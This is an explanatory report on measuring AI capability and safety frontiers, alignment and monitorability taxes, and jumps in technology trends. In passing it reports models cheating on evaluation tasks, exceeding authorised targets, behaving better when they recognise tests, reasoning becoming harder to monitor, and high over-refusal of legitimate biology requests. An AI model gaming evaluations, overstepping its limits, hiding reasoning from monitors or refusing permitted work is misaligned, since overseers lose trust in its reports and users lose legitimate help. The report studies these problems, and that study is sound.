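| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
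| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

In one year, the longest 50% horizon in the table grew about 11-fold and the longest 80% horizon about 9-fold. These factors are approximate because METR measured the first two models on an older set of tasks. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon shows no clear trend. It would have risen steadily if reliability had fallen far behind. METR also describes the trends in the two horizons as very similar and expects the same at higher success rates.

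The choice of reliability level can still change which model leads. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. Its 50% figure is very uncertain, partly because METR has few very long tasks and had to guess how long many of them take humans (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap at both levels, so neither ranking is secure.

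A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised also needs much higher reliability than 80%. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon and METR's S-shaped curve holds at the extremes, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 17 hours, that is about five minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. For example, no model could reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were impossible.

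AISI also found that newer models were more reliable on five of six benchmarks. Together with the horizons, this is good evidence that models have become much more reliable at tasks of a given length. This is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that models' failures are still hard to predict. Developers also keep giving new models longer tasks, so users who always work at the limit of what a model can do may notice no improvement.

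The record of 80% horizons stops in April 2026. Metavert reports that METR couldn't settle on even a 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

### Retries need a way to check answers

If each result can be checked, retrying failures makes an agent more reliable. Suppose a job has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and a test shows whether a step has worked. Allowing one retry per step raises each step's success rate to 1 − 0.1² = 99%, and the chance of finishing the job rises from 35% to 90%. The agent makes only 10% more attempts on average.

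This works only if a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. L would gain nothing, because it always fails the same tasks. Retries also take time and can't undo actions such as sending a payment to the wrong person.

Without a check, the user can't tell which of several answers is right. Taking a vote helps when the right answer is also the most common. With two possible answers and three independent tries, a majority vote raises a 60% success rate to 65% but lowers a 40% rate to 35%. As more votes are added, the majority becomes almost always right on the easier question and almost always wrong on the harder one. METR cites a finding by Brown and colleagues (2024) that the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew ten-thousandfold. Where no automatic check existed, choosing an answer by vote or with a scoring model stopped improving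 after several hundred attempts.

When a system retries until a checker accepts an answer, the checker's mistakes limit how reliable the system can be. If a model is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 20% of wrong ones, then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88%, of accepted answers are right. More retries make it more likely that the user gets an accepted answer, but they don't raise that 88%. On harder questions, where the model is right 10% of the time, only 36% of the answers the same checker accepts are right.

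An agent can also decline to answer when it is unsure. METR points out that the agent's success rate on attempted tasks is then not enough to judge it by. An agent that attempts 50 of 100 tasks and gets 49 right has a 98% success rate but leaves half the tasks undone. Declining is useful only if the agent can tell which answers are likely to be wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability had not improved on GAIA.

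### Averages and guarantees

Random mixing doesn't work for guarantees, though it can beat a single model on average cost and score. Suppose system X costs $1 per run and succeeds 90% of the time, while Y costs $10 and succeeds 99% of the time. Each customer's job takes ten runs, all of which must succeed.

| Arrangement | Cost per run | Average success per run | Average success per job | Worst-served customer's chance |
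|---|---|---|---|---|
| X for everyone | $1 | 90% | 35% | 35% |
| Half the customers get X, half get Y | $5.50 | 94.5% | 63% | 35% |
| A random choice for every run | $5.50 | 94.5% | 57% | 57% before the draw |
| Y for everyone | $10 | 99% | 90% | 90% |

Giving half the customers Y raises the average but doesn't help those who still get X. Choosing at random for every run gives all customers the same odds at the start, but the average success per job is lower than with a fixed split, and an unlucky customer may still get X ten times. A company that promises every customer a 90% chance of success has to use Y for everyone. A router could do better by sending X only the runs that it almost never fails, if the router can identify them beforehand.

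## Adding safety properties

An analyst can give a safety property its own axis, as with speed or reliability. The resulting frontier takes more care to interpret, because safety properties are harder to measure than cost and some of them conflict with each other.

### What a safety axis can measure

| Property | A common measure | An easy way to get a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Share of dangerous requests the model helps with | Refuse everything |
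| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests the model refuses | Refuse nothing |
| Honesty | Share of answers in which the model states what it has reason to think false | Make no claims |
| Resistance to misuse | Share of attempts to get around the safeguards that fail | Be too weak to help anyone |
| Readable reasoning | How well a reader can follow the model's written working | Attempt only simple tasks |

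Because of these easy routes, a safety score means little without a second axis such as usefulness.

A measure of accuracy is easy to mistake for a measure of honesty. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports that on a test by Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for its successor. A model can make fewer false claims just by knowing more. A test of honesty would have to check whether the model says things it has reason to think are false.

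*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for readable reasoning. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer.

Recent data on over-refusal show how much a safety score depends on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models consistently refused only 0.4–2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older set of harmless requests. On FalseReject, a newer and trickier set, the range was 15.2–45.2%. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused 20% of legitimate requests from biological research and only partly answered another 18%. Three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate requests but 51.9% of the borderline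 ones, so it was probably reacting to something other than risk.

A refusal may also come from a separate program that screens requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts, such a program blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Customers encounter both, so a frontier meant for them should use the total of 23.6%, and only a comparison of the models themselves should use the 6.2%.

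### Trade-offs within a model and shifts of the frontier

Making a model more cautious usually moves it along a trade-off, because it helps with fewer dangerous requests but also refuses more harmless ones. The frontier shifts only when a new model or method offers a combination of safety and helpfulness that nobody could get before.

*OPIUM* (2026) gives an example of each. It starts with a refusal vector, a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to make it refuse more. The paper's own method is meant to keep the safety benefit without the extra refusals. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

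| Version | Dangerous requests answered | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| With the standard refusal vector | 14.1% | 38.4% |
| With OPIUM | 27.5% | 61.3% |

The standard vector makes the model safer but worsens the other property. OPIUM improves both, so it dominates the unmodified model, but it is less safe than the standard vector. Both modified versions are therefore on the frontier. The evidence for a real shift is modest, because each of OPIUM's gains is 16 prompts out of about 320, or 5 points, with a standard error of nearly 4 points if the samples are treated as independent.

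Developers can also trace a trade-off during training. They reward the model for

w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness

and repeat the training with different values of w. Like a buyer who puts a fixed value on each point, a weighted sum finds only the models on the convex hull. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) used this procedure to test a method that trains a model to give varied answers. With one answer per prompt, the method did no better than standard training. When a scoring model picked the best of four answers, it pushed the frontier outward. Whether the safety frontier moved therefore depended on the inference budget.

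Models don't all lie on the same trade-off curve. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. If the models differed only in how cautious they were, the correlation would be strongly negative. Over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, and several models almost never helped with dangerous requests. But 21 models are too few to support the paper's conclusion that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability, because the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41.

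An older result suggests that the conflict arose partly because early models were weak. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained language models on people's preferences between answers and found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Larger preference models, which predict which answer people will choose, did better on both at once. Their performance also depended less on the mix of helpful and harmless examples in their training data.

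OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as a "Pareto improvement" in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals. Astra dominates GPT-5.6 Sol on those two axes. But OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, so adding monitorability as a third axis puts Sol back on the frontier.

### Reading the alignment tax off a frontier

The alignment tax is the capability or money given up to get a safety property. An analyst can measure it on a frontier by comparing the best choice with and without a safety requirement, at equal capability or equal cost. Suppose the six invented models from the first section have the following rates of harmful compliance, and a buyer accepts at most 1%.

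| Model | Cost per task | Score | Harmful compliance | Within the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | 40% | 4% | no |
| B | $10 | 60% | 8% | no |
| C | $5 | 45% | 0.5% | yes |
| D | $12 | 55% | 0.8% | yes |
| E | $1 | 55% | 6% | no |
| F | $100 | 75% | 0.9% | yes |

The limit changes this year's frontier from E, B and F to C, D and F. Without the limit, nobody should buy D because two other models dominate it, but both of those models break the limit.

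| Comparison | Best choice without the limit | Best choice with the limit | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost of scoring 55% | $1 (E) | $12 (D) | $11 per task |
| Lowest cost of scoring 60% | $10 (B) | $100 (F) | $90 per task |
| Highest score for $10 | 60% (B) | 45% (C) | 15 points |
| Highest score for $100 | 75% (F) | 75% (F) | none |

The tax varies along the frontier, so a single figure for it is incomplete without the score or budget at which someone measured it.

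The limit also changes the year's measured progress. Under the limit, the price of a 55% score stayed at $12 instead of falling tenfold, because E doesn't qualify. But the record score rose by 20 points instead of 15, because last year's best permitted model was D, not B.

If harmful compliance were a third axis instead of a limit, all six models would be on the frontier.

A tax measured this way can't be negative, because a requirement only removes options. Many researchers instead compare one model before and after safety training, and there the tax can be negative. Bai and colleagues found that small models did worse on a wide range of tests after this training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on questions without worked examples and equally well on questions with them. The researchers called these gains "alignment bonuses".

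### The hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot measured the effect of a safety decision when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, and it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. According to Constantin, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released version solved 81%.

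The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model is therefore slightly worse at hacking than it could have been but far better than its predecessor. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) confirms that it is strong at hacking. On three simulated networks, it did about as well as a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, which no earlier open-weight model had done.

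Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It succeeded on its own test. The uncut version would have beaten the open-model record of 85.7%, set by DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but the released version did not.

The size of the alignment tax depends on the user. For a security team that attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, it was 9.5 points. For an ordinary programmer, it is any loss in other coding skills caused by the cuts, and measuring that would require comparing both versions on ordinary coding tests. The loss was probably small, since the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

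Removing data makes more sense for an open-weight model than training it to refuse. AISI points out that users can strip the safeguards from such a model and that nobody can recall it. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in official tests. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than bypassing a refusal, although someone with suitable data and enough computing power could do it by training the model further.

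### What readable reasoning costs

A second model can monitor a reasoning model's written working (its chain of thought) for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. In one type of test, the researchers change the model's surroundings, such as by adding a hint to a problem, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. In almost every setting, monitoring the reasoning worked much better than monitoring only actions and final answers.

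To find out what developers give up for monitorability, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about a hundred, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

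OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute and the lower score that can come with choosing the smaller model. Invented figures show how the two are related.

| Choice | Cost per task | Score | Misbehaviour caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | $0.01 | 70% | 60% |
| Large model, long reasoning | $0.03 | 74% | 75% |
| Small model, long reasoning | $0.03 | 70% | 90% |

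With the score held at 70%, raising detection from 60% to 90% adds two cents per task. With the cost held at three cents per task, raising detection from 75% to 90% lowers the score by four points.

The real measurements have limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The measurements also left out waiting time.

The tax may be rising. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra was less monitorable than Sol "across most output token lengths", so shorter reasoning doesn't fully explain the drop. A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without written reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning can increase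 a model's control over what its reasoning contains, as can training on text written by other models. Wang, Low and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

Better training could instead make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. It is not yet known whether the method would work as well on the largest models.

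Monitoring also adds to the computing power needed to run a model. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers and says this takes significant computing power. A full measure of the alignment tax would include this, even though monitoring doesn't change the model's score.

### Do safety scores just track capability?

A safety benchmark may measure little more than general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested dozens of models and found that many common safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability. A developer could then present a gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

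A safety score that ranks models in exactly the same order as a capability score also adds nothing to a frontier.

The improvement can still be real for users, since a model that makes fewer false claims because it knows more misleads fewer people. But the correlation undermines the inference that someone has made progress on safety in particular. To test for such progress, an analyst can compare models of equal capability, or subtract the gain that capability alone would predict. Suppose a safety score usually rises by one point for each point on the Epoch index. If a new model is ten points higher on the index and twelve points higher on safety, only two of the twelve points need a separate explanation.

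More recent results show that the objection doesn't apply to every safety property. Astra is more capable than Sol but harder to monitor, and GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models of its time but refused most of the legitimate biology requests. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues note, since random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability.

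### Requirements that nobody should trade away

Putting harmful compliance on one axis of a chart implies that a low enough price can make up for it. Many people would reject that for the worst harms. A model that readily helps with biological weapons doesn't belong on a list of sensible choices just because it is the cheapest on the market.

Minimum requirements express this view better than axes do, and researchers and companies already use them. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on making models refuse selected kinds of request, treats as unusable any setting that makes a model refuse more than 10% of harmless prompts, however well it blocks harmful ones. OpenAI says its staff could not use Astra internally until it had passed an alignment evaluation.

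However, choosing the limit is itself a trade-off. In the invented example, tightening the limit from 1% to 0.6% would leave only C and lower the best permitted score from 75% to 45%. A model also gets no credit for doing much better than the limit requires. A reasonable compromise is to set limits for the most serious harms, use an axis for lesser ones such as needless refusals, and report the alignment tax at several limits.

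Showing that a model meets a strict limit takes a lot of testing. Suppose the rates in the example come from 1,000 dangerous prompts per model. F failed on nine, so its true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 1.7%. Even C, with five failures, could have a true rate of almost 1.2%. An evaluator would need about 300 prompts with no failures to be 95% confident that a rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.01%.

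### When a steady failure rate means growing harm

Fogelson and colleagues combine the rate of failures with their severity. If a model misbehaves in a share ε of cases, and the harm per case grows by a factor of r each year, then the expected harm after t years is

H = ε × rᵗ.

If ε is constant, expected harm grows as fast as the harm per case. Expected harm can grow even when the rate falls, as in the following invented series, where the rate halves every year while the harm per case triples.

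| Year | Misbehaviour rate | Harm per case | Expected harm per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 27 | 33.75 |

A chart of the misbehaviour rate would show an 88% improvement over three years, even though expected harm more than tripled. To keep expected harm constant, developers would have to cut the rate by two-thirds each year.

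Astra may have a higher expected harm per task than Sol, even though it was flagged less often. In a simulation with over 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But it is also the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. If its average serious incident could do more than twice as much damage as Sol's, its expected harm per task is higher.

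Nobody has measured r, though, and it doesn't have to rise with capability. The harm a model can do also depends on what its users let it access, so isolation and monitoring can limit the damage even from a very capable model. An analyst who expects harm to grow can weight failures by severity, as Rabanser and colleagues did for agents, or tighten the limit over time. If r were 3, a limit of 1% would become 0.33% after one year and 0.11% after two.

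### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is 0.2 × 5% = 1%. If its successor recognises 96% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, even though the successor misbehaves just as often in use.

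In its system card for Astra, OpenAI lists awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of its alignment results. For example, OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Better alignment could explain that result, but so could a learned ability to recognise this kind of test.

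Cost is much less vulnerable to this problem, because buyers can check a benchmark's cost figures against their own bills, whereas they may never notice rare or well-hidden misbehaviour. Tests built from ordinary work, like OpenAI's simulation with coding tasks, are probably harder to recognise as tests than artificial ones and so deserve more weight. Adding more questions of the same kind reduces the uncertainty in a safety score but doesn't correct this error, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

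## Why a jump on one measure may not be a jump of the frontier

When a new model beats the old record by an unusually wide margin, the frontier may have jumped, or the developers may have spent far more than before or given up something the score doesn't measure. Telling these explanations apart requires a definition of a jump and a way to work out how much of it came from a shift in the frontier and how much from higher spending.

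### Measuring a jump in years

The research group behind AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searched the history of technology for sudden advances, to help judge whether AI is likely to make one. It defines a discontinuity as progress that arrives far earlier than the past trend implied, and measures it in years:

size = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value.

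Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now at 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts discontinuities of at least 10 years and calls those of at least 100 years large. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

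A big step isn't always a discontinuity, because the formula subtracts the time that has passed. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out, a field that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once gets a score of zero.

The past rate is partly a matter of judgement. AI Impacts normally assumes that a trend is linear or exponential, and this choice can determine whether a jump looks large. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on the size of Royal Navy ships. The navy's ships also fit a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself increases, and by that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

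### Dividing a record between the frontier and spending

Let F(x, t) be the best score that anyone could get at time t by spending x per task, and let x(t) be what the record holder spends. The record is then

R(t) = F(x(t), t),

and its rate of change is

dR/dt = ∂F/∂t + (∂F/∂x) × (dx/dt).

The first term is the movement of the frontier at a fixed budget, and the second is movement along the frontier as the record holder's budget grows. A sudden rise in either makes the record jump.

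Suppose the frontier rises by 10 points a year at every budget, and each tenfold rise in spending adds another 10 points. With x in dollars and t in years, it might be

F(x, t) = 40 + 10 × t + 10 × log₁₀(x).

At the start, the record holder costs $10 per task and scores 50%. Developers have kept spending at $10 for years, so the record has also been rising by 10 points a year. Three months later, a company releases a model that spends $1,000 per task, 100 times as much. The record then rises by

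10 × 0.25 + 10 × log₁₀(100) = 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 points.

At the old rate, this would have taken 2.25 years, but it took a quarter of a year, so the record is two years ahead of trend. But the best score for $10 has risen from 50% to 52.5%, which is on trend.

Extra spending causes a jump only if spending rises faster than before. If spending on record holders had already been growing tenfold a year, the record would have been rising by 20 points a year. The same release would then be about 0.9 years ahead (22.5/20 − 0.25).

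AI Impacts would count neither result as a discontinuity, because it requires a jump of at least ten years. The company in the example would have to spend ten billion times as much per task to put the record that far ahead through spending alone. A ten-year minimum suits technologies such as steamships better than AI, because many AI trends are less than ten years old.

The calculation also assumes that older models could have scored higher with the larger budget. If the best of them had levelled off at 55% even with $1,000 per task, the frontier at that budget would have risen from 55% to 72.5%, and most of the gain would be a real shift. To find out, an evaluator has to run the older models at the new budget.

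The split between frontier progress and spending can also depend on the budget at which someone compares the models. Suppose a hypothetical model J and its successor K both score 40% with a limit of $10, but with $100, J scores 75% and K scores 95%. If the record passes from J with $10 to K with $100, it rises by 55 points. At $10, the frontier hasn't moved, so all 55 points seem to come from spending. At $100, the frontier has moved by 20 points, which leaves 35 for spending. Both figures are valid, so an analyst should report that the frontier contributed between 0 and 20 points.

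### The same record from different causes

The next table compares four things that could happen in the first three months to the earlier example of a frontier that rises by 10 points a year. In the third row, a new model scores 50% for ten cents but scores no higher with a larger budget.

| Event | Best score for $0.10 | Best score for $10 | Record | Cost of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 30% to 32.5% | 50% to 52.5% | 50% to 52.5% | $10 |
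| A release spends 100 times more | 30% to 32.5% | 50% to 52.5% | 50% to 72.5% | $1,000 |
| A cheap model leaps ahead | 30% to 50% | 50% to 52.5% | 50% to 52.5% | $10 |
| A new method helps at every budget | 30% to 52.5% | 50% to 72.5% | 50% to 72.5% | $10 |

The cheap model puts the best score for ten cents 1.75 years ahead of trend and cuts the price of a 50% score a hundredfold, but the record is no higher than it would have been anyway, so anyone tracking only records would miss this progress. The new method and the extra spending lead to the same record score, although the method puts the best score at every budget two years ahead of trend and the spending doesn't put the score at any budget ahead.

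The rate of progress after a jump can help distinguish a new method from extra spending. A new method often leaves many easy improvements to make, whereas a single rise in spending gives a single gain. In 1987, a new ceramic material put the record temperature for superconductivity (carrying electricity without resistance) 140 years ahead of trend. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes faster progress after a major advance as common but not universal. Computer hardware, for example, has improved at a very steady rate despite several changes in its underlying technology.

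The formula doesn't work when a model reaches a score for the first time. If nobody could get 80% at any price last month and a new model does it for $2,000, there is no earlier price to compare with, so the formula can't express the change as a number of years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats first occurrences separately because every measure that starts at zero has a first change to a positive number. For instance, the number of Xootr scooters in the world presumably went from zero to a positive number on the first day of production.

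AI Impacts argues that if a first is important, some broader measure that people had already been improving should jump too. Suppose an expert could already do the work of the 80% model for $3,000. If the model does it for $2,000, the price has fallen by a third, which is useful but not dramatic. If no person could do the work either, an analyst can still measure how much the best score for $2,000 rose.

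### When progress is held back by a threshold

Some jumps happen because steady progress on one property had no visible effect until another property passed a threshold. The speed of Atlantic crossings is an example. Passenger liners competed for the record from 1841 to 1909, and AI Impacts found only one discontinuity in that period, equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In 1919, two British pilots made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in a converted bomber, at 106 knots, which was 351 years ahead of the trend.

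Aircraft had been getting faster for years before any could fly across the Atlantic. In a simplified example, liners and planes both travel at 25 knots in year 0. Liners gain 0.25 knots a year and planes gain 5, but planes lack the range to cross the ocean until year 16. By then, liners reach 29 knots and planes 105. The transatlantic speed record suddenly rises by 76 knots, or 304 years of progress at the liners' rate, even though neither liners nor planes improved suddenly.

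The transatlantic record is the highest speed among craft with enough range to cross the ocean, which is one slice of a frontier of speed and range. Another slice, the longest distance anyone could travel at 50 knots or more, would have shown aircraft range growing gradually. Long-range missiles are a similar case. They coast for most of their flight, so they must be extremely fast to reach another continent, and the first one put the speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic about 500 years ahead of trend.

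Because of this effect, a fixed-budget score can also jump when the frontier doesn't. Suppose model B scores 60% for $10 and model F scores 75% for $100. If the price of F falls steadily by a factor of five a year, it reaches $10 after about 17 months. The best score for $10 then jumps from 60% to 75%, although the price of scoring 75% has been falling steadily. Comparing nearby budgets can distinguish this from a jump of the frontier, which would raise the best score at many budgets at once. Here, the best score for $12 will have made the same jump about six weeks before the best score for $10.

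### What the record holder gave up

A technology that jumps ahead on one measure may do worse on measures other than cost. Korzekwa observes that the first version of a new technology is usually poor on most properties because its makers concentrate on the few they need. The builders of the 1919 aircraft needed range and could sacrifice the ability to carry bombs, and the flight ended in a crash landing. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, put the speed of a short message 2,085 years ahead of trend, but it took a day to send a message about as long as two tweets and failed completely after three weeks. AI Impacts found no discontinuity between 1840 and 2015 in the amount of information a link can carry per second multiplied by its distance.

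Engineers have tried to measure such jumps against a frontier with several axes. In *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006) used data envelopment analysis, which builds a frontier from the best observed producers. They built theirs from 19 fighter jets that first flew before 1960, comparing them on top speed, flying hours between failures, payload and missile range. They estimated how fast the frontier had moved and used that rate to predict when seven later jets would fly.

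The F-5E was five times better than a mix of the older jets with the same balance of strengths. The paper's figures imply that the frontier moved by about 7% a year, so a fivefold improvement should have taken 24 years. The method therefore gave a date of 1978 for the F-5E, but it flew in 1971. Inman and colleagues explain that its designers had sacrificed range, which wasn't one of the four properties the method used. Its range of 120 miles was the shortest in their comparison.

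Seven years is also not far outside the method's usual error. Its predictions for the seven jets were off by 3.7 years on average, compared with 6.4 years for an ordinary regression.

Adding range as a fifth property wouldn't necessarily have made the F-5E look less advanced, because an extra property can't take a system off the frontier. An air force that needs a certain range should set that range as a minimum requirement instead.

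Missing properties are a general problem for measures of this kind. In *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products*, Alexander and Mitchell (1984) defined technological change as the change in the inputs needed to make a product with fixed characteristics, a measure similar to a fixed-score price. They applied it to milling machines, airliners and turbine engines, and concluded that analysts can't count on it to give adequate results because the data leave out too many characteristics.

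### The evidence from 38 technology trends

If many jumps come from spending more or sacrificing other properties, they should be more common in measures of a single feature than in measures of how well a product does its job. The AI Impacts investigation allows a rough test of this because its researchers sorted 38 trends by what each one measures. The trends covered about 21 areas, from bridges to particle accelerators, and contained 88 discontinuities of at least ten years of progress, 39 of them large.

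A "feature" is a desirable trait that isn't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" is close to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day.

| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend | Large ones per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
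| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other types | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The difference between 4.6 and 0.3 is what we would expect if the argument is right. Korzekwa gives a more direct reason to believe it, which is that many of the jumps in ship size and building height seem to have happened because somebody had the money and desire to build something huge with existing methods and materials. In the terms of the AI example, these builders moved along the frontier.

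However, the averages overstate the evidence. Ship size and structure height alone account for at least 37 of the 88 discontinuities, and their trends overlap, so one tower can set a record for structures, freestanding structures and buildings. Some trends also cover thousands of years and others only a few, so some had many more chances to jump.

The share of trends with at least one discontinuity, which is less sensitive to repeated counting, was 13 out of 16 for product features and 2 out of 6 for performance proxies. If the type of measure made no difference and the 22 trends were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 5% of the time. The trends overlap, so the true chance is higher.

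The researchers also chose trends they expected to contain jumps, so 4.6 is far too high for product features in general. This matters less for the comparison between types, unless they searched harder for jumps in features than in performance. Many of the jumps come from trends too irregular to extrapolate with confidence, and the researchers judged only 20 of the 88 to be robust. The investigation modestly supports the idea that measures of purpose are smoother, but it can't show how much smoother.

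Its two AI trends fit the pattern but add little evidence for it. The rating of the best chess program had no ten-year discontinuity between 1984 and 2018. Neither did the error rate in the image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. That contest had only two years of earlier results, so a ten-year discontinuity would have required more than five times all the progress in those years.

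There is also a theoretical reason to expect smoother progress in what people value. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. If existing guns reach only 100 metres per second, manufacturers will be willing to pay up to almost a hundred times as much to make one that passes 500. Bullet speed then jumps, but value for money barely changes, because the better gun costs far more.

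A study of consumer technology seems to show that progress does come in jumps. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) followed 25 technologies in six markets, including car batteries and computer monitors. For each technology, it recorded the property that mattered most to buyers. A model in which performance stays flat and then steps up predicted later results better than smooth curves did.

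The two findings are compatible. Sood and colleagues counted any improvement as a step, however small, and the best available performance can only change when somebody releases a better product. Many of their steps would be too small, or come after too long a wait, to count as discontinuities. They also left out price, so a step in screen resolution may have come from a much more expensive screen.

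### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb is the best-known example of a jump on one measure without a clear jump on another. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts it about 7,000 years ahead of trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, and still over 3,000 years ahead under other assumptions about the trend. There was no clear jump in the cost of that energy.

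| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, average including development | $111,000 |

By these figures, the first bombs cost more per unit of explosive energy than TNT. A very rough estimate for weapons that the United States planned in 2013 is $400 per ton, about 26 times cheaper than TNT in 1920, so any large saving came after the first bombs.

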